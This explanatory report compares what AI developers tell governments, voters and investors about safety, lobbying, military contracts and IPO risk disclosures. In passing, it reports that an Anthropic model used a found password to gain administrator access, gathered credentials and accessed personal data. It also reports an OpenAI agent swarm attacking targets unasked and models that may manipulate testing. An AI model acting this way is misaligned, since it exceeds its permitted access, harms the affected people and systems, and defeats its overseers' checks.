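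The policy is also relevant to the two statements about alignment that began this comparison. In it, Anthropic says it expects to keep the risk of sabotage by its models low but can't guarantee this, because AI may become better able "to detect and manipulate testing". It published that caveat at least two months before it signed the accord and three months before it filed its prospectus. Anthropic therefore hadn't hidden from the government the warning it gave investors, though the one-page accord had no room for it.

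Two of Anthropic's promises could still come to contradict each other. At Seoul, it accepted the clause about not developing or deploying a model whose risks it cannot keep below a limit. In 2026 it removed its own policy's commitment to reduce its models' risks to acceptable levels regardless of what competitors did. It argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. Yet the commitments page still lists the Seoul text among the pledges that the policy serves.

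Under the Seoul text, each company sets its own risk limits. Anthropic can keep both promises as long as its safeguards keep its models' risks below those limits, but not if it judged that a model exceeded its limit and then continued because its rivals had. This is a potential conflict as defined earlier, and a government that relied on the Seoul promise could reasonably ask Anthropic which document it would follow.

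### How OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI compare

The same laws apply to Anthropic's main American rivals. SB 53 requires each of them to publish a framework on catastrophic risks. OpenAI, Google and xAI must also give the EU a framework that follows the Code's safety chapter, while Meta can choose how to show it complies with the Act.

The companies' voluntary frameworks already differed when the EU's Code appeared in July 2025. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised that April, tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, but no longer tracked persuasion. Three months later OpenAI announced that it would sign the Code, which requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation, a closely related risk. Google, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its voluntary Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. Meta's framework of February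 2025 was the narrowest, covering only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. xAI's, published in August 2025, covered malicious use and loss of control.

These are differences in scope, but the law can't fully explain them, because the gap between voluntary and compliance documents varies among companies under the same laws. Google chose to treat manipulation as a severe risk in its voluntary policy too, while OpenAI and Anthropic did not. The law explains why manipulation appears in a compliance framework, but a company that leaves it out of a voluntary one is making its own judgement about how serious the risk is.

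OpenAI's stated reason was that it would handle persuasion through other means, such as its rules on how people may use its products. That is sensible if those rules are as strict as a framework would be, but usage rules don't normally commit a company to testing a model before release.

Anthropic's commitments page suggests that differences between documents may matter less in practice than they do on paper. The company labels each of its practices with the pledges it serves, often several. It labels its risk assessments with the G7 code, the Seoul commitments, a separate Seoul business pledge and an industry alliance. It also counts its Economic Index, a series of studies of how people use its models, towards the New Delhi commitments, which include publishing such findings by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. Anthropic launched the index a year before the New Delhi summit, so it had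 in effect kept that part of the promise before making it.

### Safeguards that stop at a border

xAI offers a case in which the safeguards themselves vary from place to place. Early in January 2026, users of its chatbot Grok were turning photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images, and several governments threatened action. X, the social network on which Grok operates, announced two different restrictions in the middle of the month. It said that Grok's account on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes, and that this applied to all users. It also said that it would stop users from generating images of real people in underwear or swimwear, but only in places where such images are illegal.

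The ban on editing applied everywhere, but the ban on generating images applied only where the law required it. Accounts that describe the whole change as limited to those places are therefore wrong about the editing ban. Because X stated the limit publicly, this is a difference in scope, not a contradiction. It would be a contradiction if the company had told any government that it blocked such images worldwide.

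A company's promise to follow local law can satisfy each regulator separately and still leave the harm that all of them were worried about. The person in an image may live in a different country from the user who makes it, and the image can circulate anywhere. Blocking British users from making these images gives a woman in Britain limited protection, because users elsewhere may still be able to make images of her. There is still a reasonable argument for following local law, because countries disagree about which images are acceptable and a company may not want to impose the strictest rule on everyone.

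### When the government is the customer

Governments that regulate AI models usually want more safeguards, but those that buy them may want fewer. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and several lawsuits followed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*.

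Anthropic's statements were fairly consistent in this episode. It had told the public that it limited military use, and it kept the same limits in a negotiation where dropping them would have been profitable. The Pentagon argued that a private supplier shouldn't decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. That argument is about who should have authority, and Anthropic could be wrong about it without having misled anyone.

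OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February. It told the public that the deal ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. But the terms it published allowed the department to use the models for all lawful purposes, and barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or department policy required human control.

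OpenAI's public description matches these terms only if everything it said was ruled out is also unlawful or against department policy. Critics doubted this, since an agency might lawfully buy large amounts of commercial data about Americans and have a model analyse it, which many people would call mass surveillance. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so a later change in the law would not loosen the limits. It added that it kept control of its own safety systems and would supply the models only through the cloud. Within days, OpenAI and the Pentagon also agreed to add wording against the intentional surveillance of Americans.

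The first version looks like a difference in strength, since the public heard a flat prohibition and the Pentagon received a conditional one. The two promises would have contradicted each other if the Pentagon had been free to do something that OpenAI had told the public it could not do. The most plausible example is buying data in bulk, and the added wording narrowed that gap. The word "intentional" still leaves some room, because an analyst can collect information about Americans while looking for something else.

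The Washington Examiner reports that SpaceX, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Google also signed agreements for the use of AI on military networks. In principle, what each company tells the public about military use can be compared with what its contract permits. OpenAI's case was unusually easy to examine because the company published some of the terms.

### Agreements with one government

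Companies and individual governments also sign agreements that are neither public pledges nor sales contracts. Four recent American ones differ in what the company agrees to give and how firmly it commits to giving it.

| Agreement | What companies agree to | Who is involved | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early access to models (2026) | Share early versions for testing before release | Google, Microsoft, xAI and the Commerce Department | Companies have reached an agreement |
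| Genesis Mission (December 2025) | Help to use AI for science and energy | 24 companies, the Energy Department and national laboratories | Varies from signed memorandum to expression of interest |
| Electricity pledge (March 2026) | Keep new data centres from raising household bills | Seven named companies and the president | Signed pledge |
| Framework for reviewing models (August 2026) | Let the government review frontier models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others | Voluntary, with a private text |

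The 2026 early-access agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI cover both the capabilities and the security of a model, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, leads the work, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the same body, under its former name, in August 2024. Those agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release and provided for joint research on how to evaluate and reduce risks. Access after release matters because companies often modify a model once it is on sale. If the 2026 agreements stop at release, Google, Microsoft and xAI have made a weaker promise than Anthropic and OpenAI did on the same subject.

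Anthropic's public description of its arrangement is weaker than the agreement it signed. Its commitments page says that it has worked with the American and British testing bodies, but doesn't say that either will see each new model before release.

Membership of the Genesis Mission shows even less about what a company has promised. Bloomberg Tax's *Microsoft, Google Among 24 Firms Joining US AI ‘Genesis Mission’* (2025) explains that the White House counted companies that had signed a memorandum, companies that already had projects with the Energy Department or its laboratories, and companies that had only expressed interest. OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Google are all on the list, but it doesn't show which of them have made a commitment, so it isn't comparable to a list of signed pledges.

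The August framework is the most important of the four for safety and the hardest to judge. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it came out of a White House meeting on 4 August. It overlaps with the early-access agreements, since officials examine frontier models under both. Because the text isn't public, outsiders can't tell whether it adds to those agreements, replaces them or conflicts with them. Security may justify some of this silence.

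That reason doesn't apply to the basic terms, such as which models the government may review, how long it has, and what happens if it finds a problem. The companies at the meeting know those terms and can plan their releases around them, while a smaller developer that wanted to follow them voluntarily would first have to find out what they are.

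## Do companies lobby against rules they support in public?

The leading American developers have all said that governments should regulate AI, and most have also tried to stop or weaken at least one bill. A company can support regulation and still object to a bill it considers too strict, so this opposition is not by itself hypocritical, although critics often say it is.

Two of a company's policy positions contradict each other if it holds them at the same time and no single law could satisfy both. Alder, the fictional developer, would contradict itself if it told the public that outsiders must test every powerful model before release, and in the same month asked a senator to delete that requirement from a bill. The same would be true if it told voters that the tests cost little and told the senator that they would ruin the company. To find such a conflict, outsiders need the text of what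 the company asked for, which usually becomes public only through a leak or a records request.

### OpenAI and the EU's AI Act

The best-documented case comes from documents that Time magazine obtained from the European Commission through freedom-of-information requests. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) describes them. The most important is a seven-page White Paper that OpenAI sent to EU officials in September 2022, two months before it launched ChatGPT.

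The draft AI Act placed its heaviest duties, including human oversight and traceability, on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Legislators were debating whether general-purpose systems should count as high-risk too. OpenAI argued that its language model GPT-3 was not high-risk "by itself", although people could use it for high-risk purposes. The company asked for four main changes.

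| Subject | What OpenAI asked for | What later texts contained |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose systems | An exemption for providers that forbid high-risk uses, check for misuse and take reasonable steps against it | Parliament's 2023 text had no blanket high-risk label, but put separate duties on "foundation models" |
| Content that people could mistake for human work | No high-risk label; rely on the Act's rules about telling users that content is AI-generated | Parliament left the label out |
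| Safety updates | No new compliance assessment for changes that reduce risk | The Act adopted in 2024 has no general exemption for safety updates |
| Education and hiring | A high-risk label only for uses that materially affect someone's opportunities | Legislators added an exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions |

In its first request, OpenAI asked for different conditions on an exemption already in the draft. The draft exempted any provider that told users to avoid high-risk purposes, unless the provider had good reason to expect misuse. OpenAI objected that this condition would encourage companies to "turn a blind eye to potential risks". It proposed that providers keep the exemption only if they periodically assessed the possibility of misuse and acted on what they found.

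Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, summed up the White Paper as "trust us to self-regulate". That is a little harsh as a description of this request, since OpenAI's wording would have made the checks a legal condition. But the condition was much lighter than the high-risk duties, and the word "reasonable" would have left much to the company's judgement.

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems and be able to withdraw the licence. He then toured world capitals calling for global regulation. But he also told reporters in London that he had "a lot" of criticisms of the EU's draft AI Act and that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply, a warning he soon withdrew.

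OpenAI told Time that it had commented on the 2022 draft because European policymakers asked it to, and that the Act had "evolved substantially" since then. It said it supported the EU's goal of safe AI, and a spokesperson added that it supported the separate category for foundation models.

Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, said of the request about human-like content, "They got what they asked for." But Google and Microsoft had also lobbied for lighter duties on general-purpose systems. Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022) records that in October 2022 the US government told the EU that risk-management duties for all providers of these systems would be "very burdensome" and sometimes impossible. The documents therefore show what OpenAI wanted, but not how much difference its lobbying made.

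OpenAI's point about timing is fair. The White Paper came eight months before Altman's testimony, and *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) explains that ChatGPT's popularity surprised EU legislators in between. The two statements were also compatible, because one law could have licensed the most powerful models without labelling every general-purpose system high-risk. OpenAI would have contradicted itself if it had asked the EU in spring 2023 to leave the most powerful models free of binding checks.

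A better criticism is that OpenAI was vague with the officials who were writing a law. A Commission source said that at a meeting in June 2022, the company "did not tell us what good regulation should look like". At another meeting, in March 2023, OpenAI told officials that it could instruct its AI to refuse requests for information about making dangerous substances. OpenAI had acknowledged in its technical report on GPT-4, published two weeks earlier, that users could still get round such refusals. If the Commission's record of the meeting is complete, OpenAI did not mention this to the officials.

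### Two Californian bills

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which relies mainly on transparency.

| Company | General statement | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | License the most powerful systems (2023) | Opposed; preferred federal rules | Asked California to accept compliance with federal or EU arrangements instead |
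| Google | AI is "too important not to regulate" | Opposed | No prominent public position |
| Meta | Supports "balanced" regulation | Opposed; feared for openly released models | Called it a positive step |
| Anthropic | Severe risks call for binding rules | Sought amendments, then gave cautious support | Endorsed |

In its letter against SB 1047, OpenAI argued that the federal government should lead on the safety of frontier models, and that the bill would drive engineers out of California. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that Congress had not acted and that companies could not avoid the bill by leaving the state, because it covered any developer doing business there. He also pointed out that the letter criticised no specific provision. Two former OpenAI employees complained that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation, then opposed it once there was an actual bill.

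Altman had asked for a federal agency, so OpenAI could consistently oppose a state law, but only while it still wanted the federal agency. In May 2025 he told senators that it would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI if companies needed government approval to release powerful models. That is very hard to reconcile with the licensing he had proposed two years earlier. But he made the later statement in public and no longer seemed to hold the earlier view, so this is a change of position rather than a case of lobbying against a rule he publicly supported.

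Google's general statement leaves open what good regulation would require, so the company could oppose almost any bill without contradicting it. For the same reason, Google deserves little credit for the statement. Meta's objection to SB 1047 was more specific: it feared liability for other people's changes to its models, because a developer that lets anyone download a model can't control what people do with it afterwards. A company can support regulation and still consider that liability unfair.

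In July 2024, Anthropic asked for substantial changes to SB 1047, including removing the state's power to act before harm occurred. After legislators accepted many of its amendments, it told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that it wasn't certain. Amodei described his part in a December 2026 post, which a Chinese news site quotes at length (凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026)). He had believed Newsom would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large developer was neutral, so he sketched several alternative structures for it, wrote most of the letter proposing amendments, and phoned the governor.

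Some readers were angry that the head of an AI company had helped design a law that would govern it. Their worry about influence is reasonable, but his account broadly matches what Anthropic said publicly at the time. The company openly asked for a weaker bill, then gave that version lukewarm support.

### Federal pre-emption

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to freeze most state regulation of AI for ten years, but the Senate removed the freeze by 99 votes to 1. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that Amodei had argued against the freeze in the New York Times and urged Congress to write transparency rules instead. Critics quoted by Reason replied that fifty state transparency laws would be a burden and might make models harder to understand. One of them, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, added that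 the leading state bills went well beyond transparency, to audits and even criminal penalties.

OpenAI and Google had each asked the White House for pre-emption that March. OpenAI proposed that companies get relief from state laws in return for working voluntarily with the federal government. In June the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging senators to pass the ten-year freeze.

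Many companies say they want one federal rule in place of fifty state ones. The freeze would have removed the state rules without replacing them with a federal one. Microsoft's position is especially awkward because in May 2023 it proposed licences for developers of the most capable models. If Microsoft still wanted licences in 2025, it could have supported the freeze and pressed for a licensing law separately. Evidence that it lobbied against such a law while publicly recommending one would show a contradiction.

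Supporters of pre-emption tried again later in 2025 through a defence bill. The Institute for Law & AI argued that any new freeze would probably need to come with a substantive federal AI policy to win over enough Democratic senators. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a senior House Republican, released a draft of that kind with a Democratic co-sponsor. Its contents ranged from frontier safety to whistleblower protection, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*.

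xAI went to court instead. On 9 April 2026 it sued to block Colorado's AI Act, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. A judge stopped enforcement within days, according to Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, had publicly supported SB 1047 in 2024. The two positions differ in scope, because Colorado's law mainly concerned discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, while SB 1047 dealt with catastrophic harm. A general claim that Musk supports or opposes "AI regulation" would miss this.

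OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for federal law in June 2026, eight days apart. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI's plan set out the pre-emption of state laws in far more detail than the methods, thresholds and assessors its safety rules would depend on. OpenAI may sincerely want both pre-emption and the safety rules. But if Congress enacted pre-emption first, states would lose regulatory powers before the federal safeguards worked.

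Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* sets a stricter condition. It says Congress should not override state law unless it passes a federal law "at least as strong as the framework we are proposing today".

### Anthropic's draft bill

Four months later, on 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been sharing with congressional offices. The draft can be compared closely with Anthropic's public *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), to which the company had tied its position on pre-emption.

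| Subject | Public framework, June | Draft bill, October |
|---|---|---|
| State law | Override it only if the federal law matches the framework's strongest measures, and then narrowly | Override state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |
| Evaluators | Publish standards and explore licensing | Evaluators register and certify themselves |
| Grounds for blocking a model | Several, including a missing or inadequate evaluation | A foreseeable and imminent risk of great harm |
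| Who can block it | An agency, either directly or through a court | A court, at the Commerce Department's request |

Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the harm would have to reach SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk (for example, more than $1 billion in damage) and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.

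Safety advocates compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had introduced in July. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) sets out their objections. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that a court would have to consider how blocking a model might harm its developer and users, but not how leaving it available might harm the public. He also thought the draft might make it even harder to get a court order against a model, because it would stop states from suspending models over catastrophic risks.

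Hashim adds that the Commerce Department could never have set standards for evaluators or for safe models, so only Congress could have strengthened the rules later. But he says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research.

Anthropic's explanation changed over the following weeks. At first a spokesperson said that the bill "represents the proposals" in the framework and called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, then described the draft as a translation of the framework, meant for discussion, that didn't include everything the company wanted.

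Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Cimino's reply at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino conceded that the pre-emption wording was "not precise enough" and wrote that Anthropic would revise it to make clearer that states kept an important role in areas such as standards for evaluators and a developer's ability to shut down a model. He also argued that some members of Congress wouldn't pass a safety law without limits on state regulation.

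In his December post, Amodei said that the text was not even a first draft of a complete bill, that he had never read it, and that its pre-emption clause was too broad. Congressional offices had asked for the text, and his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

The draft fails the test on pre-emption. Anthropic publicly opposed overriding state law unless the federal law was at least as strong as the company's framework. At the same time, it privately offered Congress wording that would override state law in exchange for something weaker, so Congress could not have followed both positions.

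Cimino's defence explains some of the gap, since a company can offer legislators less than it ideally wants. It explains less about pre-emption, because Anthropic had said it would accept pre-emption only if the federal law was strong. The draft would have overridden Illinois's SB 315, which Amodei calls the country's strongest state law and says Anthropic played a key part in passing.

The contradiction may still have been a mistake. Anthropic corrected its position once the draft was public, and Amodei's account suggests poor coordination more than a plan to deceive. But Anthropic first defended the bill as a faithful version of the framework, which is hard to reconcile with his later description of it.

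The framework had already listed court orders as one way to prevent abuse of the power to block models, so asking for them in the draft was consistent. Requiring an "imminent" risk made the draft weaker than the framework, but one law could satisfy both texts if it gave the government other grounds for blocking a model.

Anthropic had reason to fear abuse. The Commerce Department had imposed export controls on its Fable model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw public access, as the Institute for Law & AI describes. Cimino wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency but still apply a meaningful standard. Mowshowitz replied that the government must be able to stop a dangerous model first and argue afterwards, because some harms could be irreversible.

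### Political spending

Companies and their executives also try to influence who writes the laws. Much of the money they spend on this goes to super PACs, which are committees that can spend unlimited sums on American elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

| Who paid | Whose money | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | The company's | Its own super PACs for state elections | About $65 million committed by early 2026 |
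| Anthropic | The company's | Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards | $20 million in February 2026 |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna | Their own | Leading the Future, which favours light federal rules over state laws | $25 million in 2025 |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Their own | MAGA Inc., which supports President Trump | $25 million in 2025 |

Reports that "OpenAI" funds Leading the Future should be read with care, because OpenAI has said that Brockman gave the money in a personal capacity. His donations don't commit the company to the group's views, but he helps run OpenAI, so it is fair to ask whether the company shares them. The same distinction between personal and company money applies to Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Google, Meta and Microsoft each gave $1 million from company funds, and Altman gave $1 million of his own.

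Anthropic's donation fits its public support for regulation, though critics suspect it also wants rules that would burden its competitors. Amodei says openly that the company paid for opposition to Leading the Future. Meta's spending is harder to interpret. It set up a super PAC for California in August 2025, while the legislature was still considering SB 53, and later called the law a positive step. Meta can approve of one law and still help candidates who would pass fewer such laws. It would contradict itself if its super PAC told voters to reject a legislator for supporting SB 53.

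Campaign advertisements may not reveal such a conflict, because they often avoid the issue the donors care about. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored New York's AI safety law. An affiliated group then ran advertisements attacking him over immigration enforcement, because he had once worked for Palantir, which supplies software to the immigration authorities.

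## Do companies tell investors something different?

The American government doesn't judge whether shares sold to the public are worth buying. Anthropic states on the cover of its Form S-1, the filing that contains its prospectus, that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, has neither approved the shares nor vouched for the prospectus. Buyers have to judge for themselves, which they can do only if the company tells them enough.

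The SEC's rules require companies to discuss the main factors that make the investment risky, and to add a summary if the discussion exceeds 15 pages. These risk factors are warnings, not promises, and they partly protect the company. If Alder warned investors that somebody might steal one of its models, and somebody did, those investors would have weaker grounds for complaint because they bought the shares knowing it could happen.

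But a prospectus also describes the business and sometimes includes a letter from the founders. In these parts the company states facts and plans, which can contradict what it tells a government or the public.

### What Anthropic warned investors about

Ortutay counted 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page S-1 that Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put the risk factors at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 when Meta went public. Length is weak evidence of candour, though, because a company can write a long risk section without fearing a catastrophe. Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, came second in the same comparison with 50,400 words.

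The contents are more unusual. In the best-known passage, Anthropic writes that "concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" that advanced AI without appropriate safeguards could pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the passage in full. Nolan reports that Anthropic also says the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

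Anthropic also told investors that its models' capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Mills connects this warning with Anthropic's admission that its success depends largely on having the best models. Shareholders who want the company to beat its competitors may press it to release models before the safeguards are ready.

Some of the risk factors describe things that have already happened. Anthropic concedes that people have got round its safeguards, and that its most capable models could meaningfully help someone trying to make chemical or biological weapons. It also describes one of the incidents in which its models entered other organisations' systems. The model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed system settings and accessed an individual's personal information.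 Anthropic had already published an account of such incidents by September, so investors were not the first to hear of them.

Anthropic's IPO filing lists the company's own positions on AI safety as a risk. They could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). A recent example is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use. A district court largely sided with the company in August, but an appeals panel upheld the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label in September. Anthropic warned that the dispute could damage its reputation however the litigation ends. The company had signed the White House accord four weeks before the filing, but the accord and the risk warning are compatible, since a company can cooperate with an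 administration and still expect trouble from it.

### Beside Amodei's call for a slowdown

On 12 September, six weeks before the filing, Amodei published an essay calling for a worldwide slowdown in AI development. An Anthropic employee had resigned over safety a few days earlier, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026), which quotes the New York Times.

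Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that each frontier developer give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

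Amodei described the risk more directly than his company did in its filing. He wrote that, in his opinion, a more capable swarm as badly aligned as OpenAI's could have caused catastrophic damage. Nolan notes that Amodei has elsewhere put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. In the filing's passage on existential risk, Anthropic reports that people have raised concerns but gives no probability. The statements differ in strength, though they don't contradict each other. An investor who read only that passage could think extinction was a worry held by some of the staff, and wouldn't learn that the chief executive puts the chance at 10% or more.

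The essay and the filing agree more closely about slowing down than the essay's title, "We must slow the pace", suggests. The only step Anthropic committed to taking alone was to let in the evaluators. Fortune (2026) reported that in June Anthropic had supported a pause only if several well-resourced developers in several countries stopped under the same conditions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found the same position in the prospectus, where Anthropic would accept the evaluators but the other steps had to apply across the industry.

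Investors also learned why slowing down alone would be expensive. In a September draft of the prospectus, Anthropic said that new models drive its revenue and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is inherent to staying at the frontier, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei's essay, which was awkward but broke no promise.

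Anthropic went a little further on 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but he committed the company to waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic is also delaying its next model's pretraining, the main stage of training, by at least six weeks, and that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

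Critics thought this was far too little. Häggström (2026) calculates in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that if six more generations of Claude followed once AI took over its own improvement, the waits would add up to only 84 days. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an international agreement.

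The new commitments are a case of drift, because Anthropic changed its position for every audience at once. At each date, it told investors the same thing it told the public about slowing down alone.

The documents differ most on automated research. In September Amodei wrote that AI's improvement of itself "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". But according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic presents "closing the loop" (using AI to build better AI) as its core business plan, and tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. He is summarising a long document in one line, but other passages in the filing are consistent with his summary. Anthropic writes that its models increasingly perform its research, including safety research.

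*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a warning to investors that Anthropic may lose sight of some of its own processes, until people find them difficult to understand and control. Amodei told the public almost the same thing. The difference is the phrase "if at all", which suggests that Anthropic might decide not to automate its research, although the business plan depends on doing so.

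Anthropic can still honour both statements by automating its research carefully while it campaigns for limits on everyone. The prospectus describes a race in which a company that holds back alone will lose, and the essay proposes new rules for every company. The two statements would conflict if Anthropic concluded that it couldn't automate research safely. Amodei wrote in November that if the company stopped believing it could build AI safely, "we would stop", which would mean abandoning the plan it had described to the people who bought its shares.

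### The threshold that Anthropic announced in an amendment

A company can revise its S-1 until the sale goes ahead. Anthropic filed amendments on 2, 10 and 17 November, and the last, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), gave an expected price of $70 to $78 a share.

The earlier amendments changed an important safety passage about the automated research threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic reaches this threshold if AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress. Rijo (2026) describes the first revision in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, and Zinner compares all three versions.

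| Version | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards |
| 2 November | It had failed to notice one in time before, and might "imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, judging by the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress |

In the 10 November version, Anthropic also deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. The day before, it had published a technical report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, concluding with some uncertainty that the model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that the report and the amendment can both be true, because the report covered one model and the amendment was based on what Anthropic expected from later ones.

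Outside evidence makes the change look less sudden. In an August report, Anthropic had told the public that AI was accelerating its progress by less than a factor of two. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read the unredacted version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR thought that the public version understated the acceleration and that Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Associated Press's *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that an independent analysis found on 5 November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

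Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. If there was none, the company used its S-1, a document for selling shares, to report that it had crossed a line in its own safety policy. Anyone can read an S-1, so the company wasn't hiding the decision, but people who follow its safety work would probably have looked at the policy page and missed it.

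In this case, Anthropic gave investors more alarming news than it gave the public, and told investors first. Critics usually suspect companies of giving investors the rosier account. The most likely reason is that Anthropic had to keep its prospectus accurate until the sale, while its policy page had no similar deadline. Investors still couldn't check the decision, because it rested partly on forecasts that Anthropic had left out of its published risk report. The company said it had redacted information that could help other developers move faster.

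### What other companies tell investors

SpaceX, which owns xAI, gave about 38 of the 277 pages in the main body of its prospectus to risk factors, or 14%, according to The Straits Times. The figure for Anthropic's September draft was 31%. SpaceX also had to cover the risks of its rocket and satellite businesses in those pages, which left even less room for AI.

SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, is nearly as worried about AI as Amodei and has publicly put the chance that it ends humanity at 10% to 20%. Mills calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to give investors such extreme warnings. If that is right, SpaceX gave its investors no comparable warning, and the gap between the chief executive's public warnings and the company's filing is wider at SpaceX than at Anthropic.

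Companies that have already sold shares also warn investors about risks in their annual reports. Those reports' warnings about AI have mostly concerned more ordinary harms.

| Company | Annual report | AI harms it warned about |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Google's parent | 2024 | Damage to privacy, employment and human rights; lawsuits and loss of reputation |
| Microsoft | Year to June 2025 | Flawed algorithms, biased data and offensive or inaccurate output; harm to customers or society |
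| Meta | 2024 | Misinformation, bias, harmful content and infringement of copyright |

In May 2023, Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis, Microsoft chief technology officer Kevin Scott and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei signed a public statement calling on the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority. Only Anthropic went on to discuss that risk prominently with investors.

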